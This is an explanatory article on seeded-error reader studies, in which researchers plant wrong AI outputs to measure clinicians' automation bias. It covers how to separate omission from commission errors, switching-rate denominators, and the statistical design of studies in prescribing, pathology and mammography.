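# Seeded-Error Reader Studies of Clinician Automation Bias

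## What a seeded-error reader study is and why errors are planted

A seeded-error reader study is an experiment that measures how often incorrect output from an artificial intelligence (AI) system leads clinicians to make errors. Researchers collect medical cases with known correct answers, place an AI output beside each one, and make sure that some outputs are wrong. Clinicians then judge the cases, and the researchers work out how many decisions the wrong outputs changed. Researchers have run such experiments with mammograms, electronic prescriptions and written case histories.

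*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews trials of AI-supported detection, and in almost all of them a clinician kept the final decision. This protects patients only if the clinician notices when the AI output is wrong. The main reason to doubt that they always will is automation bias, the tendency to let an automated output replace finding and weighing the evidence oneself.

### Cases, readers and the reference standard

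A reader study is an experiment in which clinicians judge a fixed set of cases whose correct answers the researchers know. The name comes from radiology, where the physicians who interpret images are called readers. The correct answers, called the reference standard, must come from a source other than the readers being tested, such as a biopsy, a later scan or a panel of experts.

Sensitivity and specificity measure how well a reader does. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the reader calls diseased, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that the reader calls healthy. If a set of 100 mammograms has 40 with cancer and 60 without, a radiologist who recalls 32 of the 40 and 6 of the 60 has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%.

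To find out what an AI system adds, researchers have clinicians read cases with and without its output. Because readers differ from one another, and a single reader varies from day to day, health authorities often expect "fully crossed" studies, in which every reader judges every case under every condition, according to RAPS's *From X-Rays to AI*, a guide to US regulation in radiology. The FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) gives manufacturers of computer-assisted detection devices recommendations for the performance studies that support their applications to the agency. In these studies, manufacturers mainly want to know whether readers do better with the device than without it. Researchers who plant errors use much the same methods, but they look at what happens on the cases where the device fails.

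### Two kinds of error, from the cockpit

The term "automation bias" comes from aviation research of the 1990s. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues used it in *Automation Bias*, a 1998 experiment with pilots of highly computerised aircraft, to describe errors that come from using "automated cues as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A pilot who uses this heuristic, or mental shortcut, reads the alert without checking the instruments.

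The same group divided the errors into two types. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, defines an omission error as a failure to notice a problem because the automated aid did not detect it. A commission error occurs when someone follows an automated directive without checking it against other information, or despite information that contradicts it.

Her first experiment shows how researchers can provoke both. Each of 80 undergraduates flew eight short simulated flights. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. There were 100 such events. Half the students also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended the response. The researchers told these students that the aid could fail but that the gauges and the map were always right.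 The aid stayed silent on six events and, on six others, gave a directive that the instruments contradicted.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six false directives (about 65%), and nearly a quarter followed all six. Lack of information cannot explain this, since a perfectly reliable instrument was on the screen the whole time.

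Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which professional pilots saw a false engine-fire message on the cockpit display. Before the flight, the researchers had reminded them of five other indicators of a fire. Nearly all the pilots shut down an engine anyway, then stated on a questionnaire that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Mosier and colleagues likewise found pilots who "remembered" seeing confirming cues that had never appeared. Findings like these are a strong argument for planting errors instead of asking people how they use automation, because people can sincerely give wrong accounts of what they do.

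Both definitions carry over to medicine with little change. In an experiment on computerised prescribing alerts, *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) counted an omission error when a participant missed a dangerous prescription that the system did not flag, and a commission error when a participant withheld a safe medicine because of a false alert. In radiology, a reader makes an omission error by not reporting a tumour that the AI did not mark, and a commission error by recalling a healthy patient because the AI marked something.

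Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, reviewed the literature and found that automation bias can occur even when people have only one task, typically in diagnosis, where checking the automated answer is hard. The prevailing view among human-factors researchers had been that the bias appears only when people do several jobs at once, as the students in the simulator did. On that view, a radiologist reading a single image might be safe from it. However, few studies had tested the effect statistically against a control condition, so the evidence for it in medicine was weaker than the number of publications suggested.

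### Why an ordinary accuracy study cannot measure the bias

Skitka's students who had the aid performed better overall than those without it, responding correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, against 83.68. The gain came entirely from the 88 events on which the aid was right, where the aided students averaged 83.03 correct responses and the unaided students 71.85, a difference of about 11. On the 12 events where the aid failed, subtraction gives averages of 5.64 for the aided students and 11.83 for the unaided students, so the aided students got about 6 fewer right.

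Someone who saw only the totals would correctly conclude that the aid helped, but would miss the loss. The reverse mistake is also possible. In the journal abstract of *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) reported that unaided participants outperformed aided ones. That fits the events on which the aid failed, but the total in the NASA report favours the aided participants. In health care, the first mistake has been more common. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) noted in their systematic review, *Automation bias*, that most research finds better overall performance with decision support, and that the new errors it can introduce often go unrecognised.

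The loss is even harder to see when the system is more accurate. Suppose radiologists read 400 images and get 80% right without AI. They then use a system that is wrong on 20 of the images, or 5%. On the 380 images where the system is right, their accuracy rises to 90%, or 342 correct. On the other 20, it falls from 80% to 40%, or 8 correct. They now get 350 of the 400 right, so their average accuracy has risen from 80% to 87.5%. It would have been 89.5% if the false outputs had done no harm, and 85.5% if the radiologists had accepted every one of them. These two extremes are only four percentage points apart, a difference that ordinary variation among readers can easily hide.

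An investigator could ignore the average and look only at the 20 images with wrong outputs, but finding that many takes a large study when errors are rare. If 5% of outputs are wrong, a reader has to work through 400 cases to see 20 wrong ones, whereas at 30% about 67 cases are enough. A study of 100 cases at the lower rate would contain five wrong outputs, and each would move a reader's error rate on those cases by 20 percentage points. Even with 20 wrong outputs, the estimate for a single reader is imprecise. If a reader errs on 10 of them, the conventional 95% confidence interval for that reader's underlying error rate runs from about 27% to 73%. Pooling several readers narrows the interval, but it does not add images, and one odd image can still distort the result for every reader.

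Missed disease is even rarer. In MASAI, a randomised trial of AI-supported breast screening in Sweden that Sánchez summarises, radiologists working with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, and another 1.55 per 1,000 were found between screening rounds, for a total of roughly 8 per 1,000. If a system missed one cancer in five, a researcher would need mammograms from about 12,500 women to collect 20 missed cancers, which is more than any radiologist will read for an experiment. Researchers therefore build an enriched test set, with far more disease or far more AI errors than a clinic would see, and accept that readers may behave differently when errors are so frequent.

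### Where the false output comes from, and when the reader sees it

Researchers can write or alter a false output themselves (a fabricated error), or run a real AI system over an archive and pick out cases on which it failed (a selected error). They also decide when to show the output. In concurrent reading, the reader can see it before deciding. In sequential reading, the reader records a decision first, then sees the output and may revise the decision.

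In an invented case, a chest radiograph of a 63-year-old man shows a 14-millimetre nodule that the collarbone partly covers. A biopsy has shown that the nodule is cancer, but the AI output beside the film reads "no suspicious finding".

Suppose first that the researchers fabricated that output. In a concurrent study, a radiologist opens the film with the false output already on the screen and reports the film as normal. The researchers know that she missed a cancer, but not whether she would have missed it alone, so they need an unaided baseline, meaning the error rate of readers who see the same film without AI. The excess error is the difference between this baseline and the error rate of readers who see the false output. In a sequential study, the same radiologist first writes "nodule, send for CT", then sees the output, doubts herself and changes the report to normal. Her first answer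 is the comparison, and her change counts towards the switching rate, the share of initially correct decisions that readers change to wrong ones after seeing wrong AI output.

Now suppose that a real system missed the nodule and the researchers selected the film for that reason. The collarbone that hid the nodule from the software may well hide it from radiologists too. If 40% of radiologists miss the nodule without AI and 60% miss it in concurrent reading, the output accounts for only 20 of those 60 points, but a study without a baseline would attribute all 60 to it. In sequential reading, many radiologists will write "normal" before they see the output, which will then match their answer. They are wrong, but they had no correct decision to abandon, so only radiologists who spotted the nodule can add to the switching rate.

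Fabricating errors therefore gives researchers more control. They can show one group of readers a false output and another group a correct one for the same film, so the film's difficulty can't explain a difference between the groups. But an invented error may be one that no working system would make, and readers may detect it or be misled by it more easily than a real one. Selected errors avoid that problem, but they occur in cases that are often hard for everyone.

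The timing of the computer's advice affects which forms of automation bias a study can detect. Lyell and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which general practitioners chose drugs for written scenarios and, after incorrect computer advice, changed from correct to incorrect answers significantly often. This is strong evidence that the advice misled them, because their correct answers were already on record. But readers who must answer before seeing the advice have to search the case themselves, and part of automation bias is not searching. Sequential reading can therefore show clinicians giving up a finding, though it is poorly suited to showing that they never looked. Researchers need concurrent reading and a baseline to show that.

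### Kinds of evidence and the question each can answer

Experiments with fabricated errors can test whether a false output, by itself, changes what clinicians decide. Sánchez discusses one in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product, though the product was simulated. Sánchez accepts the result as proof that radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice, but not as an estimate of how large the effect is in routine screening.

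Studies with selected errors show whether the mistakes that real systems make also mislead readers, apart from any effect of the cases' difficulty. In Sánchez's example, an eye-tracking study, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. The researchers could compare the two readings of the cancers that the system had missed and see where on the image each reader had looked.

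For the many parts of medicine that don't involve images, researchers can use written cases (vignettes) and simulated clinical settings to test whether wrong advice impairs reasoning about a history, a diagnosis or a treatment. In one such trial, 44 physicians worked through six vignettes with suggestions available from a large language model, a type of AI that generates text. For half the physicians, the researchers had put serious errors into the suggestions for three of the six vignettes. The physicians could choose whether to consult the model, which is closer to how people use such tools than having a prompt fixed to every image.

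Of these sources, only observation in routine care can show how patients fare when clinicians use AI on real cases. MASAI, a trial with 105,934 participants, is evidence of this sort. It had no planted errors, the system's own failures were scattered among tens of thousands of normal mammograms, and a missed cancer might not be found until the next screening round. Such a trial can establish whether AI-supported screening finds more cancers overall, but estimating from it how often a radiologist would have caught a particular cancer without the AI output is much harder.

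## Separating omission errors from commission errors

An omission error can leave a cancer untreated, whereas a commission error can put a healthy woman through tests she did not need. The harms differ, and so do the systems, since some miss a great deal and others raise many false alarms, so a single pooled error rate is of little use. Researchers can instead calculate the excess error separately for each kind, using only the cases in which the AI gave readers an opportunity to make it:

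excess omission = P(miss | AI missed it) − P(miss | same cases, unaided)

excess commission = P(false alarm | AI gave a false alarm) − P(false alarm | same cases, unaided)

P stands for probability and the vertical bar means "given that". Comparing miss rates on the same cases matters most with selected errors, which tend to fall on cases that are hard for people too. Suppose readers working alone miss 20% of all the cancers in a test set, but 45% of the cancers that the software also misses. If they miss 60% of those hard cancers with the AI output on the screen, the excess omission is 15 percentage points. Subtracting the overall 20% instead would give 40 points.

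### A worked example from prescribing

The experiment on prescribing alerts by Lyell and colleagues includes both baselines. In it, 120 students in the last two years of a medical degree in Australia each worked through nine scenarios. Each scenario gave a short patient history and a list of three or eight medicines to prescribe, one of which was dangerous for that patient. A clinical pharmacist rated one of the nine dangers as potentially lethal, five as serious and three as significant. In the scenarios with alerts, a warning could appear after the student entered a prescription, and the student then either dropped the medicine or overrode the warning and gave a reason. Students could always check a standard drug reference.

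The researchers compared correct alerts, incorrect alerts, and no alerts. Correct alerts warned only of the dangerous medicine. In each scenario with incorrect alerts, the system failed to warn of the dangerous medicine and also warned of a safe one. In the control scenarios, the students knew there were no alerts. The researchers combined these three conditions with three levels of difficulty (a short scenario, a short scenario with an interruption, and a long scenario), and every student met each of the nine combinations once. For each student, the researchers randomly assigned the scenarios to the combinations. No student saw a scenario twice, but across the whole group the same nine scenarios appeared in every condition, which satisfies the "same cases" requirement.

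| Error | No alerts | Correct alerts | Incorrect alerts | Excess with incorrect alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omission (prescribed the dangerous medicine) | 159 of 324 (49.1%) | 28 of 338 (8.3%) | 277 of 356 (77.8%) | 28.7 points |
| Commission (withheld the safe medicine) | 24 of 324 (7.4%) | 18 of 338 (5.3%) | 229 of 356 (64.3%) | 56.9 points |

Compared with working without alerts, incorrect alerts caused about twice as many additional commission errors as omission errors. Omission errors were still more common overall. Lyell and colleagues report an omission rate 13.5 percentage points higher than the commission rate with incorrect alerts, although the difference was statistically significant only in the interrupted scenarios. Much of that omission rate cannot be attributed to the alerts, because students working without them also missed about half of the dangerous medicines. The error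 rate without alerts makes up 63% of the omission rate but only 12% of the commission rate.

Lyell and colleagues write that participants missed "28.7% more" prescribing errors, meaning 28.7 percentage points more. In relative terms, omission errors rose by 58%, and commission errors became almost nine times as frequent.

Subtracting the error rate without alerts can also change a conclusion about what makes automation bias worse. After a false alert, students withheld the safe medicine in 69.2% of short scenarios and 64.2% of long ones. The difference was not significant, and Lyell and colleagues concluded that complexity had no effect on automation bias. Without alerts, however, students withheld the same medicines in 3.3% of short scenarios and 12.5% of long ones. The excess after false alerts was therefore 65.8 percentage points in short scenarios and 51.7 in long ones. The reported tests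 compare raw rates, so they do not assess this 14-point gap.

The excesses are hard to interpret because every scenario with incorrect alerts contained both faults. A student who had just dealt with a false alert may have assumed that the system had found this patient's problem, and stopped looking. If so, the false alert caused some of the omission errors. Skitka's flight simulator study avoided this by putting the silent failures and the false directives on separate events, and a prescribing study could do the same with separate scenarios.

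The researchers also excluded interruption scenarios in which the student never opened the drug information, because the interruption appeared only when a student did so. This removed 36 scenarios with no alerts but only 4 with incorrect alerts. Students who never open a reference probably miss more errors, so the exclusions may have made the unaided baseline look too good. The effect seems small, since the short and long scenarios without interruptions kept all 120 students and together give excesses of 30.0 points for omission and 58.8 for commission.

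### When the AI output is "normal"

Errors are easy to classify when a system only issues alerts, because a warning either appears or does not. But many imaging systems give a result for every case. If the result is "normal" and the radiologist misses a tumour, one researcher can call this an omission error because the AI flagged nothing, and another can call it a commission error because the radiologist accepted a false result.

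Published definitions do not settle whether accepting a wrong "normal" label is an omission or a commission error. Mosier and colleagues' original wording, quoted in full in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring algorithms, defines a commission error as inappropriately following an automated aid's "directive or announcement". A "normal" label is surely an announcement, but the aid has also failed to detect a problem, which is how the same sentence defines omission. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, an article on patient safety, defines a commission error as a choice based on incorrect suggestions or information, which would also cover the label.

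*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* defines commission errors more narrowly, as following wrong advice despite having contradictory clinical information. A radiologist who saw a shadow but dismissed it because of the label would have made a commission error. If she had barely looked, her miss would presumably count as an omission. To apply this definition, researchers need to know what the reader noticed, which a final report of "normal" does not reveal.

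The choice can change a study's main result. Suppose readers accept a false "normal" label on 50 of 100 cancers and a false "suspicious" label on 20 of 100 healthy scans. A team that counts accepting a false "normal" label as an omission error would report an omission rate of 50% and a commission rate of 20%. A team that counts accepting any false label as a commission error would report a commission rate of 35% and no omission errors. The disputed cases may also be the most important, because automation bias is reportedly strongest when a machine advises that a case is normal, according to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*.

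The simplest remedy is to sort errors by the direction of the AI's mistake. A reader who misses disease after a false negative output makes an omission error, whether the screen was blank or read "normal", and a reader who acts on a false positive makes a commission error. This separates errors that leave patients untreated from errors that lead to needless tests. Researchers could then test the effect of the output's wording separately by showing the same cancers to two groups of readers, with a blank output for one group and a "normal" label for the other, and comparing how many each group misses.

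A team that measures only commission errors can fail to distinguish false reassurance from false alarms. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) defines commission errors as correct independent evaluations that the expert overturned after incorrect AI guidance. This definition is clear and easy to apply, but it includes both types of error.

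### Graded scales

Many clinical judgements have more than two possible answers. Radiologists who read mammograms, for example, assign a category on the standard BI-RADS scale, where 2 means a benign finding and 4 means a suspicious one that usually calls for a biopsy. Sánchez summarises the mammography experiment with simulated suggestions by the share of mammograms that readers rated correctly, which fell sharply when the suggested category was wrong. Such a figure can combine readers who decided against a biopsy after a suggestion that was too low with readers who ordered one after a suggestion that was too high. It can also include readers who changed a rating from 4 to 5, although the patient would have a biopsy either way. Researchers therefore need to report whether each wrong output was too high or too low, and whether following it would change the patient's care.

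*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) describes the tumour-cell experiment more fully than the earlier conference paper. Twenty-eight pathology experts, 25 of them pathologists, estimated the percentage of tumour cells, from 0 to 100%, in 20 images of stained tissue. More than half had over 15 years of experience. They worked first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI estimate on the screen. The errors were selected from the output of a cell-detection program that the researchers had trained on only one of the three image collections they used. The program was highly accurate on about half of the images and often far off on the rest.

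Pathologists make such estimates because a genetic test needs enough tumour DNA to work. For direct DNA sequencing the threshold is 25% tumour cells, so the researchers counted an estimate as correct if it was on the same side of 25% as the reference value. After an overestimate, a laboratory may test a sample with too little tumour, miss a mutation, and report a negative result that misleads the patient's doctors. Rosbach and colleagues note that underestimates are generally less harmful, but they report the harmful changes as one total, so the number of overestimates among them is unknown.

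A threshold also hides partial influence. Suppose the true value is 60% and an expert estimates it correctly, then sees an AI estimate of 30% and changes her answer to 45%. She has moved halfway towards a wrong number without crossing 25%, so the threshold method records nothing. Psychologists who study how people take advice use a measure that does register the change:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate)

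Here the value is (45 − 60) ÷ (30 − 60), or 0.5. A value of 0 means the expert ignored the advice, 1 means she adopted it completely, and a negative value means she moved away from it.

Rosbach and colleagues used a variant that always lies between 0 and 1. They divided the size of the expert's change by the sum of that change and the remaining distance between the final estimate and the AI estimate. The average was 0.51. This variant ignores direction. If an expert starts at 40% and the AI estimate is 60%, moving towards the AI to 45% and moving away from it to 30% both give a value of 0.25.

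Their regression analysis keeps the direction. The experts' final estimates had a weight of 0.55 on their own earlier estimates and 0.44 on the AI's. When the AI was further from the truth than the expert, its weight fell to 0.30, which suggests that the experts discounted poor advice but did not fully ignore it. Some of this weight might have appeared even if the experts had not seen the AI's output, because a second look at an image and a computer's estimate both depend on the same visible cells.

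### The switching rate and its denominator

For sequential reading, the formula for the switching rate is:

switching rate = (decisions correct alone, then wrong after wrong AI output) ÷ (decisions correct alone and followed by wrong AI output)

Only decisions that a wrong output could spoil belong in the denominator, but published rates often have a different one.

Rosbach and colleagues report an automation bias rate of 7%. In 67 of the 560 estimates made with AI, the expert crossed the 25% threshold to agree with the AI. The change corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in the other 38. The 7% is 38 divided by all 560 estimates, including those where a switch from a correct answer to a wrong one was impossible because the AI was right or the expert had been wrong from the start.

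The paper doesn't state how many initially correct estimates met a wrong AI estimate, so readers can estimate only a rough lower limit for the switching rate from the published totals. The AI was further from the truth than the expert in 234 of the estimates, which should include most of the decisions at risk. Since 38 is 16% of 234, the switching rate was probably at least 16%, more than twice the published figure. Rosbach and colleagues also infer from the 67 changes that pathologists were largely unwilling to adopt recommendations that contradicted them. The 560 total weakens that inference, because many of those recommendations may not have contradicted anyone.

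An experiment with a known error rate shows more clearly how much the denominator matters. In Goddard (2012), *Automation bias and prescribing decision support*, 26 British general practitioners each chose treatments for 20 written scenarios, before and after seeing computer advice that was wrong 30% of the time. They switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 5.2% of the 520 decisions, or about 27, which equals 17% of the 156 decisions accompanied by wrong advice. The doctors were right 50.4% of the time before seeing any advice, so about 79 of those 156 decisions should have been correct at first, and 27 is 34% of 79. This last figure is the switching rate, assuming that all 27 switches followed wrong advice and that the doctors initially did about as well on the scenarios with wrong advice as on the others. The second assumption is reasonable because the order of correct and incorrect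 advice was random.

The relation between these figures is a multiplication:

switches as a share of all decisions = (share of AI outputs that are wrong) × (share of those cases that readers first judge correctly) × (switching rate)

A system that is wrong half the time would produce a result of 7% if readers were initially right on 70% of the cases it got wrong and then switched to its answer in 20% of those. A system that is wrong 10% of the time would produce the same result if readers had the same initial accuracy and switched every time. Rosbach and colleagues find it encouraging that their 7% falls within the 6% to 11% range of earlier medical studies, and suggest that automation bias is fairly robust across settings. But Goddard's description of the four studies behind that range shows that their figures are also shares of all cases (21 switches in 272 cases in one study), and Goddard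 notes that very few health care studies stated how reliable the system was. Because such figures depend on how often the system is wrong, their agreement is weak evidence of a common tendency.

Some switches also have nothing to do with AI. Goddard concedes that a doctor may abandon a correct answer out of uncertainty, and her participants did switch more often when they were less confident. She prevented them from rereading the scenario after the advice appeared, so a second look could not explain an improvement. The pathology experts judged every image again two weeks later, and estimates of tumour cells vary widely, so some of the 38 harmful changes would probably have occurred without the program. A control group that judged the images twice without AI would show how many.

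Excess error and the switching rate are connected. Call the unaided error rate b, the switching rate s, and the share of initially wrong decisions that readers correct despite wrong AI output r. Then:

excess error = (1 − b) × s − b × r

Wrong output can add errors only among the decisions that readers would otherwise have got right, a share of 1 − b. Lyell's students gave one answer per scenario, so nobody could observe them switching answers. If wrong output never helped anyone (r = 0), the formula implies that silence turned 28.7 of the 50.9 percentage points of otherwise correct decisions into errors (56%), and that false alerts did so for 56.9 of 92.6 (61%). By this measure, the two were about equally misleading. False alerts caused twice as many additional errors mainly because far more decisions would have been correct without them.

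### Readers, cases and the number of independent decisions

If six radiologists each read 30 cases with wrong AI output, their 180 decisions are not independent pieces of evidence. A trusting radiologist may accept the wrong output repeatedly, and all six may miss a faint tumour. Goddard cautions against generalising from analyses that treat her 520 decisions as separate observations, because those analyses leave out the differences between doctors.

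Lyell and colleagues tested each level of difficulty separately, so each student contributed only one pair of results to each test. They compared the student's result with incorrect alerts to the same student's result without alerts, using McNemar's test, which draws only on pairs in which the two results differ. They reported no significance tests for the pooled totals, which contain several observations per student.

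A mixed-effects logistic model can use all the decisions at once. Logistic models work with the log-odds of an error, the logarithm of the probability of an error divided by the probability of no error. For reader i and case j, a simple version is:

log-odds of an error = β₀ + β₁ × (wrong AI output shown) + uᵢ + vⱼ

The bracket equals 1 when the reader sees a wrong AI output and 0 when the reader works unaided, so β₁ measures the effect of the wrong output. The random effects uᵢ and vⱼ allow some readers to be more error-prone and some cases to be harder than others. The model treats the study's readers and cases as samples from larger populations, and the uncertainty of β₁ reflects both. Readers almost certainly also differ in how easily wrong output misleads them, so the model needs to let the effect of the output vary by reader. Leaving that variation out usually makes the result look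 more precise than it is.

Rosbach and colleagues used linear mixed models, which suit percentage estimates, with a random effect for the participant but none for the image. The models therefore account for differences between experts, but not for an image that misled most of them in the same way. With only 20 images, this makes it harder to know how well the results would hold for other images.

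To compare omission with commission errors, researchers can add error type to the model, along with its interaction with whether the output was wrong. The interaction shows whether wrong output affects one type of error more than the other, but the answer depends on whether the effect is measured in odds ratios or percentage points. In Lyell's pooled counts, incorrect alerts multiplied the odds of an omission error by about 3.6 and the odds of a commission error by about 22, but the percentage-point increases in the error rates differed only by a factor of two. It is best to convert the model's results to probabilities and report these increases alongside the odds ratios.

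For planning a study, a simpler calculation shows how much information the repeated readings contain. The design effect is the factor by which clustering inflates the variance of an estimate:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of decisions per reader, and ρ is the within-reader correlation, which measures how much more alike two decisions by the same reader are than two decisions by different readers. With 30 decisions per reader and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 29 × 0.1, or 3.9. The 180 decisions therefore carry about as much information as 46 independent ones (180 / 3.9).

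If the average error rate is 50%, a correlation of 0.1 means that individual readers' underlying rates have a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points. Treating the 180 decisions as independent would give a 95% confidence interval of 43% to 57% for the average. Adjusting for the correlation leaves the equivalent of 46 independent decisions, which widens the interval to 36% to 64%. Allowing for the fact that there are only six readers widens it further, to roughly 31% to 69%.

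Adding cases for each radiologist barely increases the effective number of independent decisions. If the six radiologists read 60 seeded cases each, that number rises from 46 to 52, and it cannot exceed 60 however many cases they read. Twelve radiologists reading the original 30 cases would raise it to 92. These figures ignore the correlation between different radiologists' decisions on the same image. If all six read the same 30 images and this correlation is 0.2, the design effect rises to 4.9 and the 180 decisions are equivalent to about 37 independent ones.

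The calculation applies to the error rate with wrong AI output. The loss can be smaller for excess error if the same radiologists also read the cases unaided, because a generally careless radiologist makes more errors in both conditions, so much of the difference between radiologists cancels out. Radiologists still vary in how strongly wrong output affects them, and only a study with more readers can measure that variation well.

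## Reader studies with fabricated AI errors

Researchers who fabricate errors either invent an AI system and write its outputs, or run a real model and alter some of its outputs. Either way, they decide which cases get a wrong output and how wrong it is. These decisions influence how often readers follow the wrong outputs.

### Inventing an AI system or altering a real one

Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, invented an AI system for an online experiment with 92 radiologists. Each radiologist assigned a BI-RADS category to each breast in 15 mammograms, making 30 decisions. The reference standard came from the original clinical reports, and an experienced reader confirmed each category. The researchers wrote the system's suggested category for each breast and made eight of the 30 suggestions (27%) wrong. They wanted enough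 wrong suggestions to analyse, but not so many that participants would stop trusting the system.

Real products often show more than a category, so a senior radiologist drew a heatmap for each mammogram, colouring areas green, yellow or red by how likely they were to contain malignant tissue. Some participants could also open a bar chart of features such as the lesion's shape and margin. The chart appeared to explain the suggestion but showed a radiologist's ratings. Participants had to click a button to see the suggested category, so the researchers could record when they looked. Participants clicked it in 84% of the tasks, usually in the second half of an examination.

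In *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation* (2026), Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues started from a real model instead. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, they moved 30% of its recommendations up or down by one category and left the rest unchanged. This method requires less fabrication, and most of what the readers see is the model's real output.

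Altering a real model's output also causes problems, because the model already makes errors. If a recommendation is one category too high, lowering it by one makes it correct. The unchanged recommendations also include some errors. Researchers can avoid the first problem by altering only outputs that agree with the reference standard, and address the second by analysing the model's own errors separately.

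Heatmaps complicate fabricated errors because an altered category beside an unaltered heatmap may be easier to catch than a genuine error. Pesapane's team produced their heatmaps with Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of an image that most influenced a model's output. If the model rates a mass as suspicious and the researchers lower only the category, the heatmap still highlights the mass, and an alert radiologist may notice the contradiction. When a model genuinely overlooks a mass, its heatmap will often fail to highlight it too.

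Researchers can also plant errors in written interpretations. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a breast imaging simulation in which residents were shown a false numerical risk estimate with an explicit "AI interpretation". A resident given only a risk estimate must decide whether the number is high enough to act on. Adding the interpretation let the researchers check whether the resident had chosen the same wrong category or the same wrong plan for the patient as the AI.

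### How wrong, in which direction and on which cases

Planted errors have to be believable, so researchers usually keep them small. Rezazade Mehrizi's team made six of their eight wrong suggestions off by one category and the other two off by two, reasoning that real systems seldom make large errors and that many large errors would destroy trust. Pesapane's team used only one-category errors for a similar reason.

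One-category AI errors are harder to interpret than larger ones because radiologists often differ from the reference standard by one category anyway. Rezazade Mehrizi's participants gave a different category 22% of the time even when the AI's suggestion was correct. A reader who gives the wrong category after a one-category error might have chosen it without the AI. A two-category error is less likely to match the reader's own opinion, so the results need less correction for how often readers would make the same error unaided, but readers may find the suggestion less credible.

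In Rezazade Mehrizi's experiment, readers' assessments were on average furthest from the truth for the two breasts where the AI was wrong by two categories. This doesn't show that readers followed large errors more often. A reader who adopts a two-category error ends up twice as far from the truth as one who adopts a one-category error, so the average distance would be larger even if readers followed both equally often.

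The clinical importance of an error also depends on where it falls on the scale. Moving a mammogram from 1 (negative) to 2 (benign) changes nothing for the patient, but moving it from 3 (probably benign) to 4 can replace a follow-up scan with a biopsy. Rezazade Mehrizi's team left out category 1 because it is clinically interchangeable with 2. To score accuracy, the simulation with residents grouped categories 1 and 2, kept 3 separate, and grouped 4 and 5. A team that plants only errors that cross these boundaries can be more confident that following the AI's errors would affect patient care.

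The comparison between directions is also fragile, because only four of the eight suggestions were too high and four too low. Readers rated the breast too low in 73% of decisions with a suggestion that was too low, and too high in 58% of decisions with a suggestion that was too high. This difference is weak evidence that readers accept false reassurance more readily, because a single suggestion could account for it. Readers mostly ignored the suggestion that was too high for the left breast in the tenth mammogram. If only 10% of them overrated that breast, the average for the other three suggestions that were too high would be 74%, almost the same as the 73% for those that were too low.

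Balancing the directions of the errors doesn't make the cases comparable either. An incorrect suggestion for a breast in category 5 can only be too low, and if category 1 is unavailable, an incorrect suggestion for a breast in category 2 can only be too high. Suggestions that are too high therefore tend to involve healthier patients than suggestions that are too low.

The difficulty of the images also affects the result. Rezazade Mehrizi's team cite earlier research on computer-aided detection, older software that marks suspicious areas on images. The software improved radiologists' sensitivity for relatively easy cancers but reduced it for difficult ones, apparently because radiologists relied on it more when they were unsure. Researchers will therefore probably find more automation bias if they plant all their errors on faint lesions than if they plant them on obvious ones. To guard against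 this, they can have other radiologists read the images without AI, sort the images by how often those radiologists are wrong, and randomly choose which images at each level of difficulty receive a false output.

### An invented AI for mammograms

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known experiment of this kind. Twenty-seven radiologists assigned BI-RADS categories to 50 mammograms with help from a purported AI system, which displayed a suggested category and a heatmap they could turn off. Every suggestion was correct for the first 10 mammograms, but the researchers supplied an incorrect category for 12 of the other 40.

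Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment* gives the number of readers in each group and their average experience with mammography.

| Group | Readers | Mammography experience | Correct ratings, correct suggestion | Correct ratings, wrong suggestion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
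| Moderately experienced | 11 | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced | 5 | 130 months | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

All three differences are large and statistically significant, but they compare accuracy with correct and incorrect suggestions. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* describes experienced radiologists' accuracy as falling from 82% to 45.5%. The 82% is their accuracy on mammograms with a correct suggestion, and the 45.5% is their accuracy on other mammograms, where the suggestion was wrong. The drop is easy to misread as the effect of adding a faulty system, but nobody read any of the mammograms without a suggestion, which the researchers acknowledged as a limitation, as Diagnostic Imaging reports.

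Each difference therefore combines the benefit of correct suggestions with the harm of wrong ones. If the inexperienced radiologists would have rated 60% of each set of mammograms correctly on their own, correct suggestions raised their accuracy by about 20 percentage points and wrong ones lowered it by about 40. If they would have rated only 40% correctly, the gain was about 40 points and the loss about 20. Both scenarios fit the published figures, but the excess error from wrong suggestions is twice as large in the first.

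Sánchez says the experiment has strong internal validity, partly because each radiologist serves as their own control. This controls for differences between radiologists, but not for differences in difficulty between the two sets of mammograms.

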